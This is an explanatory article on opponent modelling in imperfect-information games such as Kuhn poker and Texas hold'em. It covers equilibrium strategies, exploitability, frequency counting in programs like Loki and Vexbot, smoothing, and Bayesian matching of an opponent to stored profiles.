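# Opponent modelling in imperfect-information games: inferring an adversary's strategy from its actions

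## What can a player learn about an opponent whose cards are hidden?

Opponent modelling means trying to infer how another player makes decisions from their past actions, in order to play better against them. Most research on it concerns poker, where the task is hard because a player sees every bet and fold but often never sees the cards behind them. When an opponent folds, the player can't tell from the fold alone whether it was a blunder with a strong hand or a routine choice with a weak one.

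In an imperfect-information game such as poker, a player must act without knowing everything that has happened so far. Chess is a perfect-information game because both players can see the whole position. The theory of imperfect-information games uses few terms, and a poker game with three cards can introduce nearly all of them.

### Kuhn poker

*A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (Kuhn, 1950) introduced the game and gives every optimal strategy for both players. The deck holds a jack, a queen and a king, with the king highest. Each player puts one chip, the ante, into the pot and draws one card, and the remaining card stays face down. The first player then checks (passes without betting) or bets one chip. After a bet, the second player calls (matches the chip) or folds and gives up the pot. After a check, the second player may also check, or may bet one chip, in which case the first player must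 call or fold. If nobody folds, both players turn over their cards in a showdown and the higher card wins. These rules allow five betting sequences.

| First player | Second player | First player again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| checks | checks | | higher card wins 1 chip |
| checks | bets | folds | second player wins 1 chip |
| checks | bets | calls | higher card wins 2 chips |
| bets | folds | | first player wins 1 chip |
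| bets | calls | | higher card wins 2 chips |

Suppose the second player holds the queen and faces a bet. The first player has either the jack or the king, but the second player cannot tell which and so has to treat the two positions alike. All the positions that the player to move cannot tell apart form one information set. In poker, an information set consists of the actions so far, the public cards and the player's own private cards (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012, *Bayes' Bluff*). Each player in Kuhn poker has six information sets, one for each card in each of two betting situations.

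A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each legal action at each of a player's information sets. For the second player that comes to six numbers, and four of them are easy. The king always bets and always calls, because it cannot lose. The jack never calls, because it cannot win a showdown. The queen checks after a check, since a bet would only drive out the jack and get a call from the king. That leaves two real decisions: how often to call a bet with the queen, and how often to bluff with the jack after a check. (A bluff is a bet with a hand that would lose a showdown.)

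Call the first of these probabilities c, and consider a first player who holds the jack. Checking loses one chip for certain. Betting runs into the king half the time and loses two chips; the other half of the time it meets the queen, which calls with probability c. The average result of the bluff is

½ × (−2) + ½ × [(1 − c) × 1 + c × (−2)] = −½ − 3c/2.

This equals −1, the payoff from checking, when c is one third, so the first player then gains nothing by bluffing more or less often. The first player should bluff with every jack if the second player calls less often than that, and never bluff if the second player calls more often.

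The same kind of calculation gives the bluffing probability, b. If the first player checks with a queen and then faces a bet, folding loses one chip. An opponent with the king always bets here, and one with the jack bets with probability b, so calling wins two chips with probability b/(1 + b) and loses two with probability 1/(1 + b). The average result of calling, 2(b − 1)/(1 + b), equals the −1 from folding when b is also one third.

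So the second player should call with the queen one time in three and bluff with the jack one time in three. Kuhn showed that this is the second player's only optimal strategy. The first player has a family of optimal strategies, which bet the jack with some probability between zero and one third, bet the king three times as often, and call with a checked queen with a probability equal to that of betting the jack plus one third. Any pair of optimal strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. At equilibrium the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, which is the value of the game. Kuhn tentatively attributed this handicap to the first player having to take the initiative.

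Most people do not play equilibrium strategies. A timid second player, for example, might bet and call with the king and do neither with any other card. The first player's best response, the strategy that earns the most against this opponent, is to bluff with every jack and fold the queen whenever the opponent bets. The first player then wins an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand, whereas they would lose 1/18 if both sides played equilibrium strategies. The difference, 2/9 of a chip, is the timid strategy's exploitability. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) defines exploitability in general as the additional payoff, relative to equilibrium, that the other player can obtain by countering a strategy optimally.

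### Why not simply play the equilibrium?

In many settings, a player should use an equilibrium strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's winnings are the other's losses, a player who does so will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided the players alternate seats or the rules favour neither side (Brown and Sandholm, 2019). This guarantee requires no knowledge of the opponent and no learning period.

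An equilibrium strategy does not gain much when the opponent plays badly. In rock-paper-scissors, the extreme case, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each throw with equal probability, and it ties on average with every opponent, including one who always throws rock.

*Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2011) gives the example of a poker opponent who always folds. Always raising wins far more against this opponent than any equilibrium strategy can, because an equilibrium strategy sometimes folds bad hands. In Kuhn poker, suppose the first player never bets or calls, and the second player uses the equilibrium strategy. With a king, the second player bets and wins one chip. With a queen, the second player checks and breaks even on average. With a jack, the second player bluffs a third of the time, winning one chip, and otherwise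 checks and loses one. The second player's average win is therefore (1 + 0 − 1/3)/3, or 2/9 of a chip per hand. A best response bets every hand and wins one chip each time. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026), a paper on a neural network that learns to exploit weak poker players, reports the same two figures, 0.222 and 1.000.

The player who always folds loses chips by folding kings, but less absurd mistakes can lose nothing against an equilibrium player. *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005) points out that if either player uses an equilibrium strategy, and neither makes a dominated play (one with an alternative at least as good in every situation), the first player's average stays at −1/18. Neither the timid player described above nor a reckless one who bluffs with every jack and calls with every queen makes a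 dominated play. By Murgoci and colleagues' figures, averaged over both seats, equilibrium play wins nothing from either of these opponents, while a best response wins a quarter of a chip per hand from each.

Much of the experimental work uses Leduc hold'em, a somewhat larger game than Kuhn poker, with 936 information sets instead of twelve. Each player antes one chip and draws one private card from a deck of two jacks, two queens and two kings. A shared card is turned face up between two betting rounds. Bets are two chips in the first round and four in the second, and each round allows one bet and one raise. At a showdown, a pair with the shared card beats any unpaired hand. In this game, the equilibrium strategy of Murgoci and colleagues profited from bad play, but much less than a best response would. It won 0.37 chips per hand from an opponent who raised 95% of the time, against 2.37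 for a best response. From a very cautious opponent, it won 0.03 out of a possible 0.60.

According to Brown and Sandholm, every superhuman program for two-player poker up to 2019 succeeded mainly by approximating equilibrium, as did those for checkers, chess and Go. Their program Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em with a fixed strategy that did not adapt to its opponents, although the equilibrium guarantee does not extend to games with more than two players. Libratus, which beat four top specialists at the two-player game in January 2017, did learn from its opponents in a sense. Sandholm explains in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* that one of Libratus's modules recorded the bet sizes with which the professionals had exposed weaknesses in its play, and used them to move its strategy closer to equilibrium. He contrasts this with opponent modelling,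 which tends to leave the modeller open to exploitation in turn.

Equilibrium play remains the standard for comparison. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, May 2026) tested general-purpose language models against GTO Wizard, a strong equilibrium-based player. The best model, GPT-5.5 with added rule-based poker skills, still lost 0.057 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand of hold'em).

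Modelling is therefore useful in fewer situations than the always-folding example suggests, because the opponent must make mistakes and the modeller must find them soon enough to profit. Hoehn and colleagues remark that one may play only 50 or 100 hands against a given person. Brown and Sandholm judged in 2019 that existing techniques needed too many samples to match human ability outside small games. How quickly a player can learn depends on what each hand reveals about the opponent.

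### What the actions give away

To explain why hidden cards make an opponent hard to model, Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling of Static Opponents in Imperfect-Information Games*, starts with games that have none, such as repeated rock-paper-scissors. The opponent is static, meaning that its strategy, including its randomisation, stays the same from one play to the next. A player can therefore estimate that strategy by counting the opponent's moves. If the opponent has thrown rock in 70 of 100 rounds, the estimate for rock is about 70%, and the estimates approach the true probabilities as more rounds are played.

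In a perfect-information game played move by move, both players can see which point, or node, of the game tree they have reached, so an observer only has to keep a separate count of the opponent's choices at each node. The observer gets no data on nodes that play never reaches, but it can assign every choice it sees to the correct node.

In poker, the observer may not know which card an opponent held when they acted. Suppose the first player holds the king and bets, and the second player folds. The folded card was the jack or the queen. Folding is the only sensible play with the jack, while an equilibrium player folds the queen two times in three. To estimate how this opponent plays the queen, the first player would need to know which card it was, but players don't reveal folded cards. Sometimes the first player can deduce the card. If they had bet with the jack, the fold must have come from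 the queen, because no sensible player folds the king. Hoehn and colleagues note that the small deck makes some folded cards obvious in this way. This happens much less often with a 52-card deck, so the modeller has to weigh up all the hands the opponent might have held.

The record of play is still useful when the cards are hidden, because the odds of the deal are known. Over many hands, the second player holds each card about a third of the time. Suppose the first player checks every hand, and the second player always bets the king in reply and never the queen. The second player will then bet in (1 + b)/3 of all hands, where b is again the probability of bluffing with the jack. That is a third of hands for someone who never bluffs, four ninths for an equilibrium player and two thirds for someone who always bluffs. The first player can therefore estimate b from how often the second player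 bets.

The weak point is the assumption about the king and the queen. An odd opponent who bets after a check only with the jack will bet in a third of all hands, just like the timid one who bets only with the king. A first player holding the queen should fold to the timid player's bets and call the odd player's, but the modeller cannot tell the two apart from the betting count alone. A few showdowns would distinguish them, and so might the opponent's behaviour in other situations, if the modeller already has some idea of how people play.

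### Profiles and the four steps

Card players have long sorted one another by how often they enter a hand (tight or loose) and how often they raise instead of calling (aggressive or passive), a convention described by Murgoci and colleagues. A nit is tight and passive, a calling station is loose and passive, and a maniac raises at nearly every chance. To use these types in a program, a programmer writes each one as a table of action probabilities.

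A table of this kind is a profile, meaning a stored strategy or set of action frequencies that represents one known way of playing, such as a nit's. In game theory, a "strategy profile" is instead a list of strategies, one for every player in the game, such as a Nash equilibrium. Here "profile" always refers to a single player, and a library is the finite set of profiles available for comparison.

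The next table lists a small library of strategies for the second player in Kuhn poker. The card-by-card probabilities, except those in the equilibrium row, come from Murgoci and colleagues' training opponents, including the timid player (the nit), the reckless one (the maniac) and the odd one (the jack-bettor). The "overall" columns average over the three cards, assuming the first player checks or bets regardless of the card they hold.

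| Profile | Bets after a check with J, Q, K | Overall | Calls a bet with J, Q, K | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 1/3, 0, 1 | 44% | 0, 1/3, 1 | 44% |
| Nit | 0, 0, 1 | 33% | 0, 0, 1 | 33% |
| Calling station | 0, 0, 1 | 33% | 1/2, 1, 1 | 83% |
| Maniac | 1, 0, 1 | 67% | 0, 1, 1 | 67% |
| Jack-bettor | 1, 0, 0 | 33% | 0, 1/2, 1 | 50% |

Given a library of profiles, a player can model an opponent in four steps: record the actions, match the record to a profile, use that profile to predict the next action, and choose a reply. Suppose the first player plays 180 hands against a stranger, checking in 90 and betting in 90 without regard to the card. The stranger bets after 61 of the checks and calls 58 of the bets. A maniac would do each about 60 times and an equilibrium player about 40, so the best match is the maniac. The maniac's row in the library then gives a prediction that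 can't be read from the overall counts, which is that after a check the stranger will bet with every jack and every king, and check with every queen. With the queen, the first player should therefore check and call, since the stranger is equally likely to be betting with the jack or the king, and calling breaks even while folding loses a chip. The first player should not bluff with the jack, because this opponent always calls with the queen. If the match is right, this reply wins 1/6 of a chip per hand, whereas equilibrium play from the same seat loses 1/18.

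Ganzfried describes a more general form of the cycle, in which the agent never has to commit to one profile. The agent begins with a prior, which assigns probabilities to possible opponent strategies. After each observation, it updates these probabilities to form a posterior, averages the strategies into a single opponent model, weighting each by its posterior probability, and plays a reply to that model, typically a best response.

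Either version can go wrong even in a game this small. An opponent who bets only the jack after a check and calls only with the king has an overall frequency of 33% for both actions. The best match in the library is then the nit, which leads to the prediction that every bet after a check comes from the king, when it always comes from the jack. Short records can also mislead. Over nine hands instead of 180, a nit with a run of kings can look like a maniac, and the reply that beats a maniac loses 1/6 of a chip per hand to a nit, three times what equilibrium play would have lost.

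## How are past actions recorded and turned into frequencies?

The simplest record of an opponent's play is a table of counters. Each row stands for a kind of situation, called a context, and each column for an action. Whenever the opponent acts, the modeller adds one to the matching cell.

Loki, an early program that benefited from such a table, was written at the University of Alberta to play Texas hold'em. Billings, Papp and colleagues (1998) presented it in *Opponent Modeling in Poker* as the first successful use of opponent modelling in a realistic game-playing program. In Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards and bets on them (the pre-flop round). The dealer then turns up three shared cards (the flop), a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with a round of betting after each step. Loki played limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of every bet, and usually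 faced several opponents at once.

### Loki's counters

In Loki, a context consisted of the betting round and the number of bets the player had to pay to stay in the hand: zero, one, or at least two. With four rounds, that made 12 contexts. Each had a counter for folding, one for checking or calling, and one for betting or raising, so Loki kept 36 counters per opponent. In the *Action Frequencies* section of a master's thesis on Loki, Papp (1998) defines the frequency of an action as its count divided by the count of all actions in the same context. If an opponent has faced one bet on the flop 40 times, folding 16 times, calling 18 times and raising 6 times, the frequencies are 40%, 45% and 15%.

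Recording an opponent's actions and turning them into frequencies doesn't require knowing the opponent's cards. Papp notes in *Opponent Modeling Experiments* (1998) that Loki did not even use the cards opponents revealed at showdowns.

Against a stranger, all 36 counters stand at zero, so Loki needed default frequencies to start from. Papp (1998), in *Expert-Defined Values*, lists them:

| Bets to call | Fold | Check or call | Bet or raise |
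|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 or more | 70% | 20% | 10% |

Billings, a poker expert as well as a researcher, chose these values by judgement. Until a context held 20 observations, Loki mixed the defaults with the observed frequencies in proportion to the number of observations. Suppose an opponent has faced one bet eight times and raised four times. The observed raise frequency is 50% and the default is 20%, so Loki's estimate is

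8/20 × 50% + 12/20 × 20% = 32%.

The defaults no longer counted after the twentieth observation, a threshold that Papp (1998) calls arbitrary in the section *Default Frequencies*. Every hand has a pre-flop round but many end before the river, so the counters for late rounds fill slowly. According to the same section, when a late round had too little data, Loki used the same player's frequencies from the round before, on the assumption that people don't change style drastically between rounds.

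### From an action back to the cards

A frequency can predict what a player will do next. Loki also used frequencies to infer which cards a player probably held when they took an action. If someone raises only a fifth of the time, their hand is probably in the top fifth when they raise.

Papp (1998), in *Re-Weighting System*, gives the example of a player who has faced two bets before the flop 100 times, raising 20 times, calling 70 times and folding 10 times. If the player always raises with the best hands and folds the worst, the raises come from hands ranked above 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the calls from hands between 0.10 and 0.80. Loki treated such thresholds as blurred because nobody follows them exactly.

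For each opponent, Loki stored a weight for every two-card hand the opponent could hold. After the flop there are 1,081 such hands, because Loki can see five of the 52 cards. A hand's weight is the probability that this opponent, if dealt that hand, would have played as observed so far. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the probability of each hand. The starting weights came from the opponent's pre-flop frequencies, so a hand the opponent would normally have folded began with a very low weight.

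After each informative action, Loki multiplied every weight by a factor:

factor = (s − μ + σ) / 2σ, but never below 0.01 or above 1.

Here s is the strength of the hand, a score from 0 to 1 that combines its chance of being best now with its chance of improving. The threshold for the observed action is μ, and σ is the uncertainty around it. Billings and colleagues work through a flop of 3♥ 4♣ J♥ on which the opponent bets, with μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.2. For A♣ Q♦, with a strength of 0.64, the factor is (0.64 − 0.6 + 0.2)/0.4 = 0.60. The results for five of their hands are:

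| Opponent's possible hand | Weight before the bet | Strength | Factor | Weight after the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A♣ J♣ (pair of jacks) | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5♠ 5♥ (pair of fives) | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| A♣ Q♦ (no pair) | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Q♠ 10♠ (no pair) | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| J♣ 4♥ (two pair) | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

No factor exceeds 1, so a bet makes strong hands more likely only by making other hands less likely. The bet takes A♣ Q♦ from barely more likely than Q♠ 10♠ to about 67 times as likely. J♣ 4♥ would now be an excellent hand, but it stays unlikely because this opponent would almost certainly have folded it before the flop. The minimum factor of 0.01 prevents Loki from ruling out any hand.

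The opponent's own frequencies determine μ. The value of 0.6 suits a player who bets 40% of the time. For a tight player who bets 20% of the time, μ is 0.8, and with the same σ a bet cuts the weight of A♣ Q♦ from 1.00 to 0.10. For a loose player who bets 60% of the time, μ is 0.4 and the weight stays at 1.00.

Loki then used the weights to estimate the strength of its hand. Suppose it holds A♦ Q♣ on the same flop. Of the 1,081 hands an opponent might hold, 628 are worse, 9 tie and 444 are better. If ties count as half, Loki is ahead of a random hand 58.5% of the time. With modelling, each possible hand counts in proportion to its weight. An opponent's bet mostly lowers the weights of hands that Loki beats, so it lowers Loki's estimate of its chances.

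This method assumed that opponents rank hands as Loki does. It also made poor use of calls, because the first version of the program distinguished little more than folding from staying in. *As a reweighting factor* (Peña, 1999) describes how the next version, Loki-2, fixed this. Loki-2 assigned each possible hand a probability of folding, calling and raising, then applied Bayes' rule to the hidden cards by multiplying each hand's weight by the probability of the observed action. Suppose a pair of aces has a weight of 0.90, and an opponent holding it would raise 80% of the time and call 20%. If the opponent calls, the new weight is 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18, whereas the old method would have left it high.

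### Did modelling help Loki?

Billings and colleagues tested the method by having versions of Loki play one another at a ten-seat table, with two copies each of five programs. Three did no reweighting and differed only in style, with one basic, one tight and one loose. The fourth used generic modelling, which reweights hands after each action but applies the same default frequencies to every opponent. The fifth used specific modelling, which starts from the same defaults but after 20 observations relies entirely on each opponent's own record. To reduce luck, the researchers played each deal ten times with the seats rearranged, so every player held every set of cards once.

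Over 100,000 hands, the two modelling programs quickly moved ahead of the other three. In another test, one copy with specific modelling played nine copies of the basic program at stakes of $2 and $4. After 100,000 hands, it was about $5,000 ahead, and the basic players had lost an average of just over $550 each. Its profit was five cents per hand, or 0.025 small bets (a small bet is the $2 bet of the first two rounds).

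The benefit of keeping a separate record for each opponent is less clear. Billings and colleagues called the specific version more successful than the generic one, but Papp (1998), in *Specific Opponent Modeling (SOM)*, judged the two versions comparably successful and found no significant advantage for either. Against people on an internet server, the generic version won 0.07 small bets per hand and the specific version 0.08, in games where luck mattered a great deal. *Learning to Play Strong Poker*, by Schaeffer, Billings and colleagues, describes a later experiment in which two enhanced copies of Loki played eight ordinary ones over 25,000 games. Generic modelling improved the result by 0.031 small bets per hand, with a margin of error of 0.019. Specific modelling had not yet significantly improved this stronger version of the program.

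The choice of opponents probably explains part of this. They were all variants of Loki, and the default frequencies in the 1998 test came from how the generic program played. The defaults therefore fitted the opponents fairly well from the first hand, so there was little to gain from keeping individual records. Billings and colleagues expected specific modelling to gain more against people, whose styles vary more, but they had too few hands against people to check. Papp also suspected that Loki's 12 contexts were too crude. Some players who have called one bet in a round automatically call the next, but Loki treated both calls as equally informative.

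### How far to trust a frequency

Even a perfectly steady player produces uneven counts. If a player raises with probability p in some context, independently each time, the frequency of raises in n observations has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a player who raises 30% of the time, this gives:

| Observations | Standard error | Where the frequency falls about 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
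| 10 | 14 points | 2% to 58% |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 21% to 39% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 27% to 33% |

Halving the error takes four times as many observations. In the Kuhn poker library described above, the nit bets after a third of checks and the maniac after two thirds. A hundred observations are nearly always enough to tell them apart, but ten often aren't. The equilibrium player bets after 44% of checks, which is close enough to the nit's frequency that even a hundred observations leave some doubt about which of the two is playing.

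With one or two observations the raw frequency is close to useless, and with none it is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. Ganzfried and Sandholm avoid both problems in their method, deviation-based best response, by pretending to have seen the opponent act N times already, in the proportions a prior strategy would produce. Their estimate is

(prior probability × N + observed count) / (N + total count).

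This is called smoothing. Suppose the prior strategy raises half the time, N is 5, and the opponent has raised three times in ten actions. The estimate is (0.5 × 5 + 3)/(5 + 10) = 5.5/15, or about 0.37, which lies between the prior's 0.50 and the observed 0.30. After 300 raises in 1,000 actions, the estimate would be 0.301, and the prior would hardly matter. After a single action that happened to be a raise, the estimate would be 0.58, compared with a raw frequency of 1.

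The numbers of imaginary observations can be treated as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which serves as a prior over the opponent's action probabilities in one context. If pₐ is the unknown probability of action a and αₐ is that action's parameter, the prior density is proportional to the product of the terms pₐ^(αₐ − 1). If the opponent takes each action cₐ times, the likelihood of that record is proportional to the product of the terms pₐ^cₐ. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Multiplying them adds the exponents, so the posterior is another Dirichlet distribution, with parameters αₐ + cₐ. Its mean for each action is (αₐ + cₐ) divided by the sum of all the posterior parameters. Setting αₐ to N times the prior probability of the action gives the smoothing formula.

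Loki's mixture of defaults and data did the same job by a cruder rule. The two rules give the following weights to the observed frequency, with the rest going to the default or prior:

| Observations | Loki | Smoothing with N = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 17% |
| 5 | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 67% |
| 20 | 100% | 80% |
| 100 | 100% | 95% |

Loki gave the data less weight at first, then relied on them entirely at 20 observations, when the standard error for our 30% raiser is still ten percentage points. With a larger N, chance affects the estimate less, but an unusual player takes longer to recognise. Ganzfried and Sandholm chose 5 so that the prior would still dominate after one or two observations but the data would soon outweigh it in common situations. They did not test other values, and they note that changing their settings could greatly affect the results.

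Smoothing cannot help where the prior is wrong and there are no data to correct it. Ganzfried and Sandholm's program faced an opponent that always raised. The program played the first 1,000 hands with a near-equilibrium strategy, which seldom led to a series of raises on the river, so its model of the opponent in that situation was still mostly the prior. Under that prior, the opponent would fold weak hands to a raise. In hand 1,006, the program reached the river with a very weak hand and raised as a bluff. The opponent kept raising, and the program lost a significant amount of money.

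### Choosing the contexts

Every frequency depends on which situations the modeller counts together. Broad contexts collect data quickly but mix situations in which the opponent behaves differently. Loki's contexts, for example, ignored the number of players still in the hand. Suppose an opponent bets on the flop 60% of the time against one player and 20% of the time against three, and meets each situation equally often. Loki's counter will settle at 40%, which is off by 20 percentage points in both situations, and more data will not correct it. The error also distorts Loki's estimate of the hidden cards. After a bet, Loki would give A♣ Q♦ a weight of 0.60 in both situations, but with the true frequencies its formula would give 1.00 against one player and 0.10 against three.

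Papp considered a finer scheme that also recorded the number of active opponents and the number of raises so far in the round, each in three classes. That would have made 108 contexts instead of 12, which are hard to fill with the data from a short match. Southey and colleagues consider matches against people that last no more than two or three hundred hands. If such a match yields 300 decisions by the opponent, spread evenly, each of 12 contexts receives 25 observations and each of 108 receives about three. For a player who raises 30% of the time, the standard error of the estimated frequency rises from 9 percentage points to more than 25. About a third of the time, such a player will make three decisions without raising, which gives a raw frequency of zero. In practice the decisions are spread unevenly, so a few pre-flop contexts fill up while many later ones stay empty.

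Adding still more detail quickly worsens the shortage. The finest useful division gives every information set its own counters, and the number of information sets typically grows exponentially with the number of turns (Nguyen, Seo and Wang, 2026, *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*).

Vexbot, a later Alberta program for two-player limit hold'em, got around the dilemma by recording in detail and grouping the data only when making an estimate. In *Game-Tree Search with Adaptation in Stochastic Imperfect-Information Games*, Billings, Davidson and colleagues (2006) count 6,561 betting sequences per player that lead to a showdown. Collecting enough data on all of them could take many thousands of games. They found that it was often preferable to group the sequences by the two players' combined number of raises, although this very crude grouping has only nine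 classes.

Vexbot combined observations from several levels of detail. A level with n observations received 1 − 0.95ⁿ of the weight left over from the finer levels. Suppose the exact betting sequence has occurred five times, a somewhat broader class 20 times and an even broader class 75 times. The exact matches then receive 23% of the weight, the next level 50% and the third 27%, which leaves less than 1% for the coarsest level. As exact matches accumulate, the estimate relies more on them. Vexbot also gave recent observations more weight than old ones.

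Vexbot beat all six computer opponents in matches of at least 40,000 hands each. It won 0.60 small bets per hand from Poki, which also modelled its opponents but was built for the ten-player game, and 0.05 from Sparbot, which approximated equilibrium play. Vexbot typically needed several thousand hands to find Sparbot's weaknesses. Against four human players, its win rate rose markedly after the first 200 to 400 hands, which the researchers attributed to its modelling. However, those matches lasted only 773 to 3,739 hands, and luck dominated the results.

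## How is the record matched to a known profile, and what does the match predict?

The stranger who bet after 61 of 90 checks and called 58 of 90 bets was easy to match by eye, because only the maniac's row in the library came close on both counts. Shorter records often fit several profiles about equally well. Bayes' rule deals with this by giving every profile a weight instead of naming a winner. After some play, a profile's posterior weight is

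(prior weight × likelihood of the record) / (sum of these products over all profiles).

### Three profiles and ten bets

Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker has bet with the king ten times, and the opponent has folded seven times and called three times. The library holds three profiles, which all always fold the jack but differ in how often they call with the queen. A tight player calls with it 10% of the time, an equilibrium player a third of the time, and a loose player 80% of the time.

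Against a king, the opponent is equally likely to hold the jack or the queen, so the chance of a call is half the profile's calling rate with the queen. For the loose player this is 40%, so the likelihood of the observed sequence of three calls and seven folds is 0.4³ × 0.6⁷ = 0.00179. If the three profiles have equal prior weights, each one's posterior weight is its likelihood divided by the sum of all three likelihoods, 0.00317.

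| Profile | Calls with the queen | Calls a bet from the king | Likelihood of the record | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 10% | 5% | 0.00009 | 2.8% |
| Equilibrium | 33% | 16.7% | 0.00129 | 40.7% |
| Loose | 80% | 40% | 0.00179 | 56.5% |

The loose profile is the most likely, by a small margin. Each call multiplies the odds of loose against equilibrium by 0.4/0.167, or 2.4, and each fold multiplies them by 0.6/0.833, or 0.72. Three calls and seven folds nearly cancel out, leaving odds of 1.4 to 1. The tight profile is very unlikely, because a tight player would call only one such bet in 20.

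Small differences add up quickly as the record grows. If the opponent called 30 of 100 bets, the odds would be 26 to 1 in favour of the loose profile over the equilibrium profile. That confidence could be misplaced, because a 30% calling rate suggests someone who calls with 60% of queens, and no profile in the library does that. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, proves that Bayesian matching can settle on a wrong profile and stay there no matter how long the record gets.

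The prior matters most when the record is short. If the first player believes that 70% of opponents play the equilibrium strategy, 20% are tight and 10% are loose, the same ten hands give posterior weights of 82% for equilibrium, 16% for loose and 2% for tight.

### What the match adds to the count

To predict the next action, the modeller averages the profiles' predictions, weighting each by its posterior weight. With equal priors, the chance that the opponent calls the next bet from a king is

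0.028 × 5% + 0.407 × 16.7% + 0.565 × 40% = 29.5%.

The raw frequency was 30%, so for this one prediction the library has added almost nothing. Its value lies in the predictions for each hidden card. The jack never calls, and the queen calls with a probability of 59%, the weighted average of 10%, 33% and 80%. If every profile also calls with the king, the first player can predict the response to bets with other cards:

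| First player's card | Opponent's possible cards | Predicted chance of a call |
|---|---|---|
| King | jack or queen | 29.5% |
| Queen | jack or king | 50% |
| Jack | queen or king | 79.5% |

When the first player holds the jack, the opponent calls most of the time, so a bluff loses an average of 1.39 chips, compared with a loss of one chip for checking. A first player who applied the 30% calling rate to the jack would wrongly expect the bluff to gain an average of 0.10 chips, by winning one chip 70% of the time and losing two chips 30% of the time.

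A complete profile also predicts how the opponent will play in situations that have not come up yet. Suppose each of the three players bluffs with the jack after a check exactly as often as they call with the queen. The predicted bluffing probability is then also 59%, even though the first player has never checked to this opponent. A first player who checks the queen and faces a bet should therefore call, because calling loses half a chip on average and folding loses one. This prediction depends on the link between calling and bluffing in the profiles, so it would be wrong for a calling station, who calls freely but never bluffs.

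The match does not have to be exact. Hoehn and colleagues plot the second player's sensible strategies as points in a square, with the probability of calling with the queen (c) along one side and the probability of bluffing with the jack (b) along the other. Three lines through the equilibrium point, where c and b are both 1/3, divide the square into six regions. The same reply is best throughout each region, so finding the right region is enough to exploit an opponent fully. The line c = 1/3 determines whether the first player should bluff with the jack, and the line b = 1/3 determines whether the first player should call with a queen after checking it. The third line is c = b, and the first player should bet the king if c is greater than b and check it if c is smaller.

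So deciding whether to bluff with the jack is easier than it looks from the posterior weights. Not bluffing is right against the loose player and loses nothing against the equilibrium player. It is a mistake only against the tight player, whose posterior weight is 2.8%.

### Three ways to use the posterior

In larger games the opponent may act several times in a hand. Southey and colleagues compute the likelihood of a hand by multiplying the probabilities a profile assigns to the opponent's actions. The odds of the deal and the modeller's own action probabilities are the same whichever profile is correct, so they cancel. A showdown shows the modeller which cards to look up in the profile, but after a fold the modeller has to sum over all the cards the opponent might have held, as in the Kuhn example.

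The researchers describe three ways to choose a reply once the profiles have their weights:

- Bayesian best response finds the strategy that earns the most on average over all the profiles, weighted by their posterior probabilities.
- Max a posteriori response, or MAP, is a best response to the single most probable profile.
- Thompson's response picks one profile at random, with probability equal to its posterior weight, and plays a best response to it for the whole hand.

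In the Kuhn example, MAP and the Bayesian best response both have the first player not bluff with the jack. They can give different answers when the evidence points to two very different players. Suppose the weights are 55% for the tight player and 45% for the loose one. Compared with checking, a bluff with the jack gains 0.35 chips against the tight player and loses 0.70 against the loose one. MAP uses only the tight player's profile, so under MAP the first player bluffs every time. The Bayesian best response is to check, because bluffing changes the average result by 0.55 × 0.35 − 0.45 × 0.70, a loss of about 0.12 chips per jack.

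Southey and colleagues warn of this danger with MAP. They also warn that a player who always replies to the same profile may never try the actions that would show the profile to be wrong. With Thompson's response, the player occasionally replies to less likely profiles, which lowers the expected payoff in the short run but keeps producing evidence about them.

### Why an average opponent is enough

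*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) proves that any strategy earns exactly as much on average against a distribution of opponents as it does against one opponent who plays the distribution's mean. Finding the best reply to the whole distribution is therefore not much harder than finding the best reply to a single opponent. Ganzfried and Sun suspect that others already knew the result, but they had not seen it stated.

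The proof relies on payoffs being linear. Let s be a pure strategy, meaning a complete plan for the game with no randomisation, and let u(r, s) be the payoff of reply r against it. An opponent who plays each plan s with probability m(s) gives the reply an average payoff of

Σ m(s) u(r, s).

If the modeller is unsure of the probabilities m(s), the expected payoff is the average of this sum over the posterior. Since u(r, s) does not depend on m, the average can move inside the sum:

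E[Σ m(s) u(r, s)] = Σ E[m(s)] u(r, s).

The right-hand side is the payoff against the average opponent. For example, bluffing with the jack has a payoff of −0.65 chips against the tight player, −1 against the equilibrium player and −1.70 against the loose one. The average weighted by the posterior is −1.39, the same as the payoff against a single opponent who calls with a queen 59% of the time.

Ganzfried points out, however, that averaging the action probabilities separately at each information set does not generally preserve the payoffs. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to be a player who calls every bet or one who folds to every bet. Separate averages give a 50% chance of calling the first bet and a 50% chance of calling the second. But an opponent who has called the first bet must be the caller, and will certainly call the second. The modeller should instead average the probabilities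 of whole sequences of actions, which gives a 50% chance that the opponent calls both bets and no chance that they call the first and fold to the second. In Kuhn poker the second player acts only once per hand, so averaging separately is correct.

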